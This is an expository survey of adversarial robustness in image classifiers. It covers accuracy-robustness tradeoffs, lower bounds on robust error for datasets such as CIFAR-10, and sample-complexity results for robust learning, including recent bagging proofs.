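Real networks show similar differences between norms. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite tests in which a digit classifier trained to resist L∞ changes fell to 35% accuracy under L2 attacks and to zero under L0 attacks. Another digit classifier had 80% accuracy under L2 attacks but 8% under L∞ attacks. The researchers who ran the tests said the first classifier had overfitted to the L∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree, because even the best possible boundary for L∞ attacks can run close to the data in the L2 norm.

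## Would the best boundary be both accurate and robust on real images?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another adversarially, with L∞ perturbations of up to 0.031, or 8/255. The first had 93.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, while the second had 83.5% and 43.5%. The training method could have caused the drop in clean accuracy, or the boundary that is most accurate under attack could be less accurate on clean photographs, as it is for some of the simple distributions above.

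Ordinary networks show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet networks and finds that smaller changes fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, fooling a network with 80% accuracy takes an L∞ change about a third as large as fooling one with 60%. The paper suggests that a network has to be sensitive to small differences to distinguish similar classes, such as breeds of dog. This comparison doesn't show how robust the best boundary would be, because ordinary training doesn't optimize for robustness.

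### When accuracy requires a fragile feature

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution for which accuracy and robustness necessarily conflict. One strong feature usually matches the label, while many weak features are each very noisy and only slightly correlated with it.

Suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, while 1,000 weak features each have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.1 for class A and −0.1 for class B. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and an attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can't change its answers. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, but the same attacker can swap the two classes' averages and reduce its accuracy to 0.1%.

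A better classifier can't avoid this, because after the attack, a class A input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like a natural class B input with a wrong one. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It must therefore misclassify at least four-fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them, which limits its robust accuracy to 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. At 99.9% clean accuracy, the limit is 1.9%.

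The conflict depends on the norm, as in the earlier example with 100 weak coordinates, because reversing all 1,000 weak features takes an L2 change of about 6.3. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) prove that for two equally common, normally distributed classes with the same spread, the same classifier is best at every attack budget if the attacker's norm matches the shape of that spread.

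### How far apart are images of different classes?

Yang and colleagues reply that real images of different classes are far apart, unlike the inputs in this distribution. They call a distribution r-separated if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and they measured the smallest L∞ distances between classes in four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers.

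| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. A boundary has to pass between the two closest images with different labels, so it can be robust around both only if the attack budget is less than half the distance between them. For CIFAR-10, half the distance is 0.106, or 3.4 times the budget. For SVHN, it is only 1.5 times the budget.

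Yang and colleagues then prove that every r-separated distribution has a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy for budgets up to r. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. A natural input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by ε, it is at most ε from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least 2r − ε from the others. Its own class stays closest as long as ε is less than r. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked image would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

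This is the halfway boundary that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied. It doesn't require a function that changes abruptly. If the scores are the distances divided by r, the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

But the classifier requires knowing every image that each class could contain. With only a training set, it gives each image the label of the nearest training image. The table shows that test images are far from training images of the wrong classes, but not that they are closer to training images of the right class.

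A finite sample also cannot show that the underlying classes are separated. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from the example with 1,000 weak features. Any two inputs of opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 3 apart in L∞, because at least one noisy feature would differ by that much. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can only bring together inputs that are within 0.4 of each other. The sample would therefore easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier is both accurate and robust on that distribution.

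Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect robustness on the full distribution. They argue that images of different classes that nearly touch must be rare, because none appeared in the test sets, but the example shows that this doesn't follow in high dimensions. They also point out that Tsipras and colleagues' limit applies only when the budget is at least the gap between the class averages on each weak feature, while attacks on images use budgets far below r. But that gap and r are different distances. In the example, the class averages differ by 0.2 on each weak feature, while individual inputs are more than 3 apart.

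Their training experiments are better evidence that present networks lose more accuracy than necessary. They added dropout to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for classifying an image and an altered copy differently. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.8% to 93.5% and robust accuracy from 58.1% to 63.2%. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 0.2 and 3.7 percentage points. A network already at the limit could not have improved on both measures. But all the robust networks were still less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones, so a smaller conflict between accuracy and robustness could remain at that limit.

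### The lowest possible error on real datasets

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal used optimal transport, the matching method described earlier, to calculate the lowest possible robust error for pairs of image classes. For L∞ attacks, this minimum was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

L2 attacks gave more informative results. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) used 5,000 training images from each of two classes. For handwritten 3s and 7s, a perfect classifier was possible up to a budget of about 3.0. For two CIFAR-10 classes, the limit was about 4.0, eight times the 0.5 at which Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network failed on every image.

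The 2021 paper gives the lowest possible cross-entropy, the loss that networks usually minimise in training, for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. A classifier that gives each of two classes a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693. At a budget of 5.0, the lowest possible loss was 0.401, and an adversarially trained network had a loss of 0.451.

With more than two classes, the calculation has to include conflicts among three or more images. Suppose three equally likely images belong to different classes, and the attacker can make any two of them identical. If the attacker can also make all three identical, the best classifier is right a third of the time. If not, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes is right half the time.

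Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, turned these conflicts into a linear program. For handwritten 1s, 4s and 7s, they found these minimum robust errors:

| L2 budget | 1,000 training images per class | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 25.9% |

The exact calculation was too slow for all ten classes, so Dai and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits on the minimum error. The two limits nearly coincided at the budgets researchers normally use. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, there were millions of conflicts among three or four images, but including them made no difference.

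Trained networks have robust errors far above these minimums. On ten-class CIFAR-10, the best network with provable robustness had a robust error of 60% at a budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2, where the minimum is zero. Dai and colleagues also trained a network with TRADES to distinguish planes, birds and ships. At a budget where almost no errors were necessary, its robust error on the training images stayed near 60%, compared with 67% for guessing, so it had failed to fit even its training examples.

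The table also shows a weakness of the method. The minimum error rises as the sample grows, because more images of different classes come within reach of each other. The 2021 paper tested this on normally distributed data in 100 dimensions, where the true minimum is known. At small budgets, the samples gave a minimum of zero even though the classes overlapped. A minimum of zero for CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a perfect classifier exists for new photographs. The positive values for digits are more reliable, because on average a sample can only understate the true minimum.

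### Do ambiguous labels limit robustness?

Zhang and Sun (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. They cite 62.84% as the best certified accuracy in 2023. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which a proof rules out every successful attack, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

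Zhang and Sun start from the fact that some images are ambiguous. A picture that looks like a cat could show the back of a dog, and people who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed about more than a third of the images. To estimate how much the classes overlap, Zhang and Sun replace each training image with a small probability distribution around it and add up the distributions for each class. They then blur the result by averaging over all changes within the budget. They find the best boundary for the blurred data and count as failures all inputs within the budget of that boundary, plus any misclassified inputs farther away.

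The transport calculations treat each training image as a single point with a definite label, so two images conflict only if an attacker can alter them until they match. But Zhang and Sun's clouds can overlap even when the images are far apart. Their estimated limit therefore depends on the width of the clouds, which is hard to determine from a finite sample in 3,072 dimensions. Ambiguity alone accounts for only a small part of the limit, since Zhang and Sun estimate that the best classifier for unaltered images would misclassify about 3% to 5% of them on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

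Their formula also describes only one boundary, and another may do better. Suppose 80% of inputs belong to class A and are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on a line, while the other 20% belong to class B and all lie at 5. With a budget of 1, the blurring spreads class B from 4 to 6, where it becomes denser than class A. This puts the boundary for the blurred data at 4 and 6, so the formula counts every input between 3 and 7 as a failure. The supposed limit on robust accuracy is then 48%, but a classifier that always answers A reaches 80%.

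Measurements on CIFAR-10 contradict the estimate too. Networks have reached about 71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and their robust accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high, because the larger budget includes every change the smaller one allows. Attacks can overstate robust accuracy by missing errors, but they would have to miss many at 2/255 for the estimated limit to hold.

### Images with a known best classifier

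In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2021), Eitan Richardson and Yair Weiss avoided the problem of finite samples by constructing realistic image distributions for which they could calculate the Bayes classifier. They then compared its robustness with that of networks trained on images from those distributions.

They had developed a suitable kind of image model in 2018, which *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) also uses. It is a mixture of normal distributions, each of which varies mainly in a few directions, with a little independent noise on every pixel. For digits with 784 pixels, a mixture of ten components with ten main directions each has about 94,000 parameters, compared with about three million if they could vary in any way. The Bayes classifier calculates how probable an image is under each class's mixture and picks the most probable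 class.

Richardson and Weiss derived conditions under which the Bayes classifier is provably robust, but it is not robust for every distribution, even when the classes are easy to distinguish. For example, two equally common classes might have the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 along some direction. The Bayes classifier then assigns only inputs within 0.03 of the average to the narrow class. It is right 98.7% of the time, but an attacker who can change an input by 0.1 can push every input of the narrow class across the boundary.

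Even when the Bayes classifier was robust, convolutional networks trained on the same data consistently learned a vulnerable boundary. Support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel, which classify an image by its distances from training images, consistently learned a robust one. For these distributions, the most accurate possible boundary is also robust, and some training methods can find it. This is stronger evidence that the learned boundary is at fault than measurements on finite datasets provide. However, mixtures of normal distributions may leave out the fine detail that helps to classify real photographs.

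Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that low-dimensional structure can make the Bayes classifier robust. In their simplest model, a short list of k latent numbers determines each image. The latent numbers are normally distributed around one centre for each class, and a matrix W turns them into d pixel values. The gap between the Bayes classifier's clean and robust accuracy vanishes as d grows if

ε / σ → 0

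where ε is the L2 budget and σ is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction in the latent space. For L∞ budgets, √d × ε replaces ε. The reason is that a change of length ε to the image can't move the latent numbers by more than ε/σ.

The effect can be large. Suppose d is 3,072, each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25 within a class, W stretches every direction equally, and the latent class centres lie 2 standard deviations from the boundary, on opposite sides. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite an estimate that CIFAR-10 has about 35 intrinsic dimensions.

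| Latent dimensions | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 | Distance between class centres in pixel space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 350 | 97.7% | 90.7% | 3.0 |
| 35 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 9.4 |

With fewer latent dimensions, the same pixel variation goes into fewer directions, so each direction is stretched more and the class centres move farther apart. Javanmard and Mehrabi also fitted mixtures to handwritten digits and found that the gap between clean and robust accuracy vanished as the ratio of pixels to latent dimensions grew.

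The theorem has two limitations for photographs. First, it applies to a version of the Bayes classifier that ignores off-manifold directions, and a boundary that tilts in those directions can be just as accurate on natural images. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier avoids this tilt in their model. Second, σ depends on the weakest latent direction. Prach and Lampert found that CIFAR-10 components with only about 2% of the variance are enough for 85% accuracy, so some useful directions in photographs may be very weak.

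### Human vision

People label photographs accurately, and a change of 8/255 rarely alters their answers. Since human judgement is itself a classifier, this suggests that a boundary can be both accurate and robust on real images. This is partly true by definition, because people also decide which labels are correct.

But nobody has attacked people as effectively as researchers attack networks. Strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which nobody can calculate for a human brain. Researchers can only design a change that fools artificial networks and test whether it affects people too.

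Some of these changes also affect people's judgements. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second. Changes designed to fool several networks at once made people more likely to choose the wrong class. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of a photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on the 0–255 scale.

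In the second study, people had a slight preference when forced to choose, which is different from mistaking an elephant for a cat. Gaziv and colleagues got people to choose the wrong animal most of the time, but with much larger changes, averaging about 20 steps per colour value. Human vision is therefore good evidence that an accurate classifier can withstand the usual budgets on most photographs. It doesn't show how much larger the budget could be, because a better attack on people might succeed with smaller changes than any found so far.

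## How many training examples does a robust boundary need?

Human vision suggests that some boundary is both accurate and robust on photographs, at least for the usual perturbation budgets. A learning algorithm still has to find such a boundary from a finite training set. The number of examples it needs (the sample complexity) can be far larger for a robust boundary than for one that is only accurate. But two proofs from 2026 show that this gap disappears if we count examples for the worst possible distribution.

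### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two normally distributed classes with opposite centres, which the learner has to estimate from examples. Each input might be, say, a list of 3,072 numbers. Each number has an average of either +1 or −1 in class A, and the opposite average in class B. Every number also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5.

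A simple learning rule reverses the signs of the class B examples, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Its accuracy is then approximately:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

With one example, 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. This does little harm on natural inputs, because the classifier adds up 3,072 contributions and most of the noise cancels. But the amount an L∞ attack can shift a linear classifier's score grows with the sum of the absolute weights, where noise doesn't cancel. Noise makes the weights about four times as large as they should be, so an attacker can shift the score by about 6,250, while a typical score is 3,072. Averaging 20 examples removes most of the noise and reduces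 the possible shift to about 1,900.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this gap grows with the dimension d. If the noise is just low enough for one example to give an accurate classifier, the averaging rule needs on the order of ε²√d examples to become robust. If each input above had 150,528 numbers, like an ImageNet photograph, and we raised the noise to keep clean accuracy from one example at 98%, robustness would take about seven times as many examples as before.

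No other learning rule can do much better. Suppose the class centre is itself random, with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution around zero. After seeing n examples, a learner has a best estimate z of the centre. Given only those examples, new inputs of class A are spread around z and new inputs of class B around −z. An attacker who subtracts z from the first and adds it to the second makes the two classes identical, so any classifier learned from those examples is wrong half the time, whatever algorithm produced it. The attack is possible as long as no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value. With few examples the estimate stays close to zero, so the attack succeeds until n reaches ε²√d / log d, up to a constant.

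The shape of the distribution matters as much as its dimension. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and is slightly more likely than not to match its class's pattern. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any L∞ change smaller than 1, and can then learn from a single example. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a digit network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

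### A robust rule that takes millions of examples to learn

Prach and Lampert constructed problems with a much larger gap. Their construction needs only ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 dimensions to defeat every learner that has n training examples. For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, that is 23 dimensions.

Each of the first 22 coordinates is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss, so together they specify one of the 2²² = 4,194,304 corners of a 22-dimensional cube. A rule φ assigns a class to each corner. It can be any rule, so knowing the class of one corner need not help predict the classes of its neighbours. The 23rd coordinate is +δ for one class and −δ for the other, where δ is tiny, so its sign is enough to identify the class.

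A classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate is always right on natural inputs and needs no training. A perfectly robust classifier also exists. It ignores the last coordinate, rounds the others to +1 or −1, and looks up the class of the resulting corner. Neighbouring corners are 2 apart, so no change shorter than 1 can alter its answer.

But the learner doesn't know φ. An attacker with a budget of δ can set the last coordinate to zero, so that only the corner indicates the label. The 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the corners and give no information about the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, a learner can therefore be right on the corners it has seen and on half of the others, which limits its robust accuracy to 50.6%. Reaching 90% would take about 6.7 million examples, and each additional coordinate would double that number.

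This depends on φ being arbitrary. If the learner knew that φ copied or reversed one of the 22 coordinates, there would be only 44 candidates, and ten examples would usually be enough to identify the right one. The difficulty therefore comes much more from the number of robust rules the learner can't rule out in advance than from the number of dimensions.

Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are enough if the inputs lie in a cube of side 1 and some classifier is perfectly robust at an L∞ budget of δ. Inputs of different classes are then at least 2δ apart. If the cube is divided into boxes of side δ, a new input that falls in the same box as a training example is at most δ away from it, so the two belong to the same class. By the same reasoning as for r-separated classes, copying the label of the nearest training example gives the right answer for that input even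 if an attacker moves it by less than δ/2. With 37 times as many training examples as boxes, on average at most 1% of new inputs fall in a box without a training example, however unevenly the data are spread.

The number of boxes is about (1/δ)^d. For CIFAR-10, δ can be set to 0.1, which is just under half the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured between classes. The bound is then 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. This is far more than needed, because photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube. Prach and Lampert measured how quickly the distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour shrinks as the dataset grows, and found that the images behave as if they had about 28 dimensions. Even so, halving that distance would take 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as many images. Reducing it to about 1 would take at least 10³¹. These figures apply to one crude learning rule, and networks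 generalise much better than that rule does.

### How robustness grows with the training set

Experiments confirm that networks trained to be robust on photographs have too little data. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network that classified almost every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but on test images it had about 87% clean accuracy and only 47% robust accuracy. They also trained networks on subsets of different sizes from three datasets. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, a house-number dataset with over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did.

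Prach and Lampert trained networks designed for robustness on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 36/255 by about five percentage points. More computation on the same images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

The networks could have fitted their training images better. One of them fitted the training set almost perfectly even when the budget was raised about sevenfold, to 1, but it did much worse on test images. The special architecture didn't prevent generalisation either. The same network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified robust accuracy with one loss function, and 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another.

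At five points per doubling, robustness requires much less data than the hypercube suggests. If the trend continued from 62% at 50,000 images, certified robust accuracy would reach 90% at about 2.4 million. It probably wouldn't continue that far, because the curve has to flatten as it approaches 100%, as it did for handwritten digits. Prach and Lampert found that the trend extends to larger sets of artificially generated images, although the gains eventually shrink if the network doesn't grow too. The budget is also small, so we can't use the trend to estimate how much data a larger one would need.

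They suggest that the gain per doubling is steady because a classifier's answer on a test image may depend on only a few similar training images. The chance that the nth training image is one of those few is roughly proportional to 1/n, and adding up 1/n over the training set gives roughly the logarithm of its size. The explanation fits the curve, but they didn't test it directly on trained networks.

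### Inputs without labels

Much of the extra data doesn't need labels. In the example with 3,072 numbers, one labelled input gives a classifier that is right 98% of the time on natural inputs. That classifier can label thousands of new inputs, and the learner can average them as if the labels were correct. The 2% of labels that are wrong shorten the average slightly but hardly change its direction, and a linear classifier depends only on the direction.

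Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove that in Schmidt and colleagues' first model, this procedure, called self-training, needs no more labels to produce a robust classifier than an accurate one requires. It uses more inputs in total than fully labelled robust training, but only by a constant factor. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion, with one labelled example and on the order of √d unlabelled ones. Self-training still works when some of the unlabelled inputs belong to neither class, but it needs more data. Carmon and colleagues find that if half of the unlabelled inputs are irrelevant in this way, the method needs about twice as many relevant ones.

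They also tried this on photographs. They took 500,000 unlabelled images from the collection that CIFAR-10 came from, labelled them with an ordinary network, and trained a new network on these and the original labelled images with a robust loss. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy under their strongest attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on the labelled images alone. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. On SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and still gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy. Using the true labels instead added at most one more point.

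*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) extends the argument beyond particular distributions. A robust learner can reduce the number of labels it needs by an arbitrarily large factor if it has as many unlabelled inputs as fully supervised training would need labelled ones. In ordinary learning, unlabelled inputs don't allow such a reduction in the worst case.

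Using unlabelled data makes examples easier to obtain but doesn't reduce the number needed. In the hypercube problem, the last coordinate of every natural input gives its label, so no one has to label the data, but a learner would still have to see most of the four million corners.

### When staying inside the class fails

Learning theorists often look for guarantees that hold for every distribution. To get them, they compare the learner with a fixed class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and measure the size of that class by its VC dimension v, the size of the largest set of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, v equals the input dimension d.

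If some member of the class makes no errors on the distribution, ordinary learning takes on the order of v/ε′ examples to reach an error of ε′, ignoring a term for the desired confidence. Returning a member that fits the training examples is nearly this efficient. The robust version of this method, robust empirical risk minimisation, returns the member with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Adversarial training is meant to approximate it.

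Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this rule can fail completely, even for a class of classifiers with v = 1. In one example, 300 inputs are far apart and all have the label "positive". Each classifier outputs "positive" everywhere except at 100 single points, called holes, where it outputs "negative". Each of a classifier's holes is within the attacker's reach of a different input, and no two classifiers share a hole. An attacker can therefore fool a classifier on exactly the 100 inputs near its holes.

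Now suppose one classifier is the target and natural data includes only the 200 inputs that are not near its holes, so the target is perfectly robust. A learner that has seen 100 of these inputs can rule out holes near them, but it can't determine which 100 of the other 200 inputs are near the target's holes. Any member of the class it returns must also have 100 holes. On average, at least half of those will be near natural inputs, so the attacker can fool it on at least a quarter of the data.

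More examples would solve this problem, but Montasser and colleagues combine larger and larger versions of it into one infinite class that still has v = 1. If the learner chooses a member of that class, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

A learner that can return a classifier from outside the class does not have this difficulty. It can return the majority vote of any three different members. No two of them share a hole, so at every point at least two of the three output "positive". The majority vote therefore has no holes, even though every member of the class does. Theorists call such a learner improper, and one that must return a member of the class proper.

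Single-point holes are artificial, and a network with continuous scores can't have them. But the example still shows that low robust error on the training set need not carry over to new data, even when the class is small.

Montasser and colleagues then proved that an improper learner can succeed for every class with finite v. But their bound on the number of examples was roughly v × v*/ε′, where v* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of members of the class for which inputs exist that produce every possible combination of their answers. It is about v for linear classifiers, but it can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for v = 10. In *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022), the same three researchers found a learner with the best possible worst-case sample complexity, and a measure of complexity that determines which classes are robustly learnable.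 They conjectured that this measure is at most a constant times v, but the question took four more years to settle.

### A vote over many training runs

In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, published in August, Montasser (2026) proved that on the order of v/ε′ examples are enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) published an independent proof in September, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Both results hold for any class with finite v and any set of changes the attacker may make, as long as some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. No learner can do better in general, because ordinary learning, the special case in which the attacker can change nothing, already needs that many examples.

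Both learners use bagging: they train the same rule on many random parts of the data and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. In the simplest version of Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner, a robust empirical risk minimiser is trained on every subset of the training set, and each answer is decided by majority vote.

The proof starts with n training examples on which some member makes no robust errors. We leave out each example in turn, hold the vote over all subsets of the others, and count the left-out examples on which an attacker can fool the vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that this count is at most 60v, however large n is. An example that the learner hasn't used is no different from a new one, so the average robust error on new data is at most about 60v/n.

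For each of the q examples, we fix one altered input that fools the vote. The vote on example i fails only if at least half of the subsets without i produce classifiers that misclassify its altered input. Half of all subsets leave out i, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce classifiers that misclassify that input. On average, a subset's classifier therefore misclassifies at least a quarter of the q altered inputs, so at least one in 16 of the classifiers must misclassify at least a fifth of them.

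Such large sets of errors are rare. A robust empirical risk minimiser correctly classifies every allowed alteration of its own training examples. So if a classifier is wrong about the altered version of example i, its training subset excludes i. If it makes r of these errors, its subset excludes all r corresponding examples, which is true of only one subset in 2^r. Any particular list of at least q/5 errors can therefore come from at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the subsets.

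The number of possible lists is also limited. A class with VC dimension v can label q fixed inputs in at most (2.72 q/v)^v ways when q is at least v. So the lists with at least q/5 errors account for at most that number times 2^(−q/5) of all subsets, and we already know that they account for at least 1/16:

1/16 ≤ (2.72 q/v)^v × 2^(−q/5)

As q grows, the exponential factor shrinks much faster than the number of lists increases, and the inequality fails once q exceeds 60v. For v = 1 there are at most q + 1 lists, and the inequality fails once q reaches 49.

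The argument depends on the vote, because an attacker who has seen a single classifier can search for inputs it gets wrong. To fool the vote, the attacker needs one altered input that half of the classifiers get wrong. Classifiers trained on different subsets share few such errors, because each is correct near its own training examples.

This bounds the average error. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri repeat the vote on the first t examples for many values of t, then take a vote among the resulting predictors. If no member of the class is perfectly robust, their learner needs on the order of v/ε′² examples to come within ε′ of the best member, which again matches ordinary learning. This learner uses separate data to choose how large a majority to require. Montasser's bound for this case is larger by a logarithmic factor.

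Hanneke and Shaeiri also found a condition under which a proper learner is enough. For any collection of members of the class, some single member must match the collection's majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the collection differ from that vote. The learner can then use that member in place of the vote, and needs on the order of k v log k / ε′ examples. In the class with private holes, k grows with the number of members, which is consistent with the failure of proper learning there.

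### How many training runs does the vote need?

A vote over every subset of 50,000 examples is impossible to compute. Both papers show that a random sample of training runs is enough, and that the number of runs needed is on the order of v*, plus a term for the desired confidence. These runs can happen in parallel, whereas each step of the 2019 method depended on the results of earlier steps.

Montasser proves that the dependence on v* is sometimes unavoidable. For every v, he constructs classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 for which any algorithm with fewer than v* training runs has a robust error above 20% at least a third of the time. This holds no matter how many examples the algorithm has or how it combines the trained classifiers. In ordinary learning, three runs and a majority vote are enough.

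The case v = 1, where v* is 3, shows why two runs can fail. Each input in this problem fools at most one member of a very large class of classifiers, and the member that is never fooled on natural data is hard to find. Suppose two runs have returned classifiers f and g. If a positive input fools f but not g, then f answers "negative" and g answers "positive". If a negative input fools g but not f, the two classifiers give those same answers. No way of combining f and g can therefore separate the two inputs, although their correct labels differ.

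Montasser also shuffles the inputs at random, so that nothing else about a new input reveals its class. More training examples don't help, because they give no information about how he shuffled the inputs that the learner hasn't seen. Adding a third classifier helps, because only one of the three can be wrong about any input. For larger v, up to 2^v − 1 classifiers can be wrong about the same input, so a reliable majority vote needs one more than twice that many classifiers, which is v*.

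The lower bound applies to algorithms that can use the class only by requesting robust empirical risk minimisers. An algorithm designed for a particular class could need fewer runs. For many natural classes, including linear classifiers, v* is also at most polynomial in v.

### Allowing the learner some tolerance

Another way to reduce the number of training runs is to relax the requirement slightly. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, compare the learner's robust error at a budget r with the lowest robust error that any member of the class achieves at a slightly larger budget, (1 + γ)r. Users rarely care about the exact budget, so a tolerance γ of a few per cent makes little difference to them.

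When some classifier in the class is perfectly robust at the larger budget, one training run is enough. The learner finds a robust empirical risk minimiser for that budget, then smooths it by labelling each input with the majority of the minimiser's answers over a small ball of radius γr around the input. This removes isolated holes, because a single point takes up no volume in the ball. The smoothed classifier may still lie outside the class. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that this is sometimes unavoidable, since proper learning can fail for a class with v = 1 even with tolerance.

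The drawback was that their bound on the number of examples also grows with the input dimension and the logarithm of 1/γ. For 3,072 dimensions and a tolerance of 10%, these two factors multiply v by more than 7,000, ignoring constants. Montasser's result removes both factors and requires no tolerance, but it requires many training runs instead of one.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, considers the weaker goal of robustness to most allowed changes instead of all of them. This goal can have the same sample complexity as ordinary learning. But it gives much less protection against an attacker, because random changes almost never cross a flat boundary, even a nearby one.

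### Why the two kinds of result agree

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that learning to be robust takes no more examples than learning to be accurate when the guarantee has to cover every distribution. This is compatible with the hypercube problem, in which a learner needs no examples to be accurate and millions to be robust, because those counts are for one particular problem.

In the hypercube problem, a class containing only the classifier that reads the last coordinate allows perfect accuracy, but that classifier isn't robust. To learn robustly, the learner needs a class with a robust member for every rule φ that could be correct. Such a class can label the corners in every possible way, so its VC dimension v is 2^(d−1), or 4,194,304 for d = 23. A number of examples proportional to v is therefore still exponential in d. The 2026 theorems compare robust and ordinary learning within the same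 class, but in the hypercube problem robust learning needs more examples because it requires a far larger class.

In the Gaussian model, some linear classifiers are both accurate and robust, so robustness doesn't require a different class. In d = 3,072 dimensions, the number of examples that suffices for every distribution is on the order of 3,072 divided by the target error, with or without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues' distribution is far easier than the worst case, since accuracy takes one example and robustness takes on the order of √d, or about 55. Robustness still takes more examples than accuracy on that distribution, even though neither number exceeds the worst-case bound.

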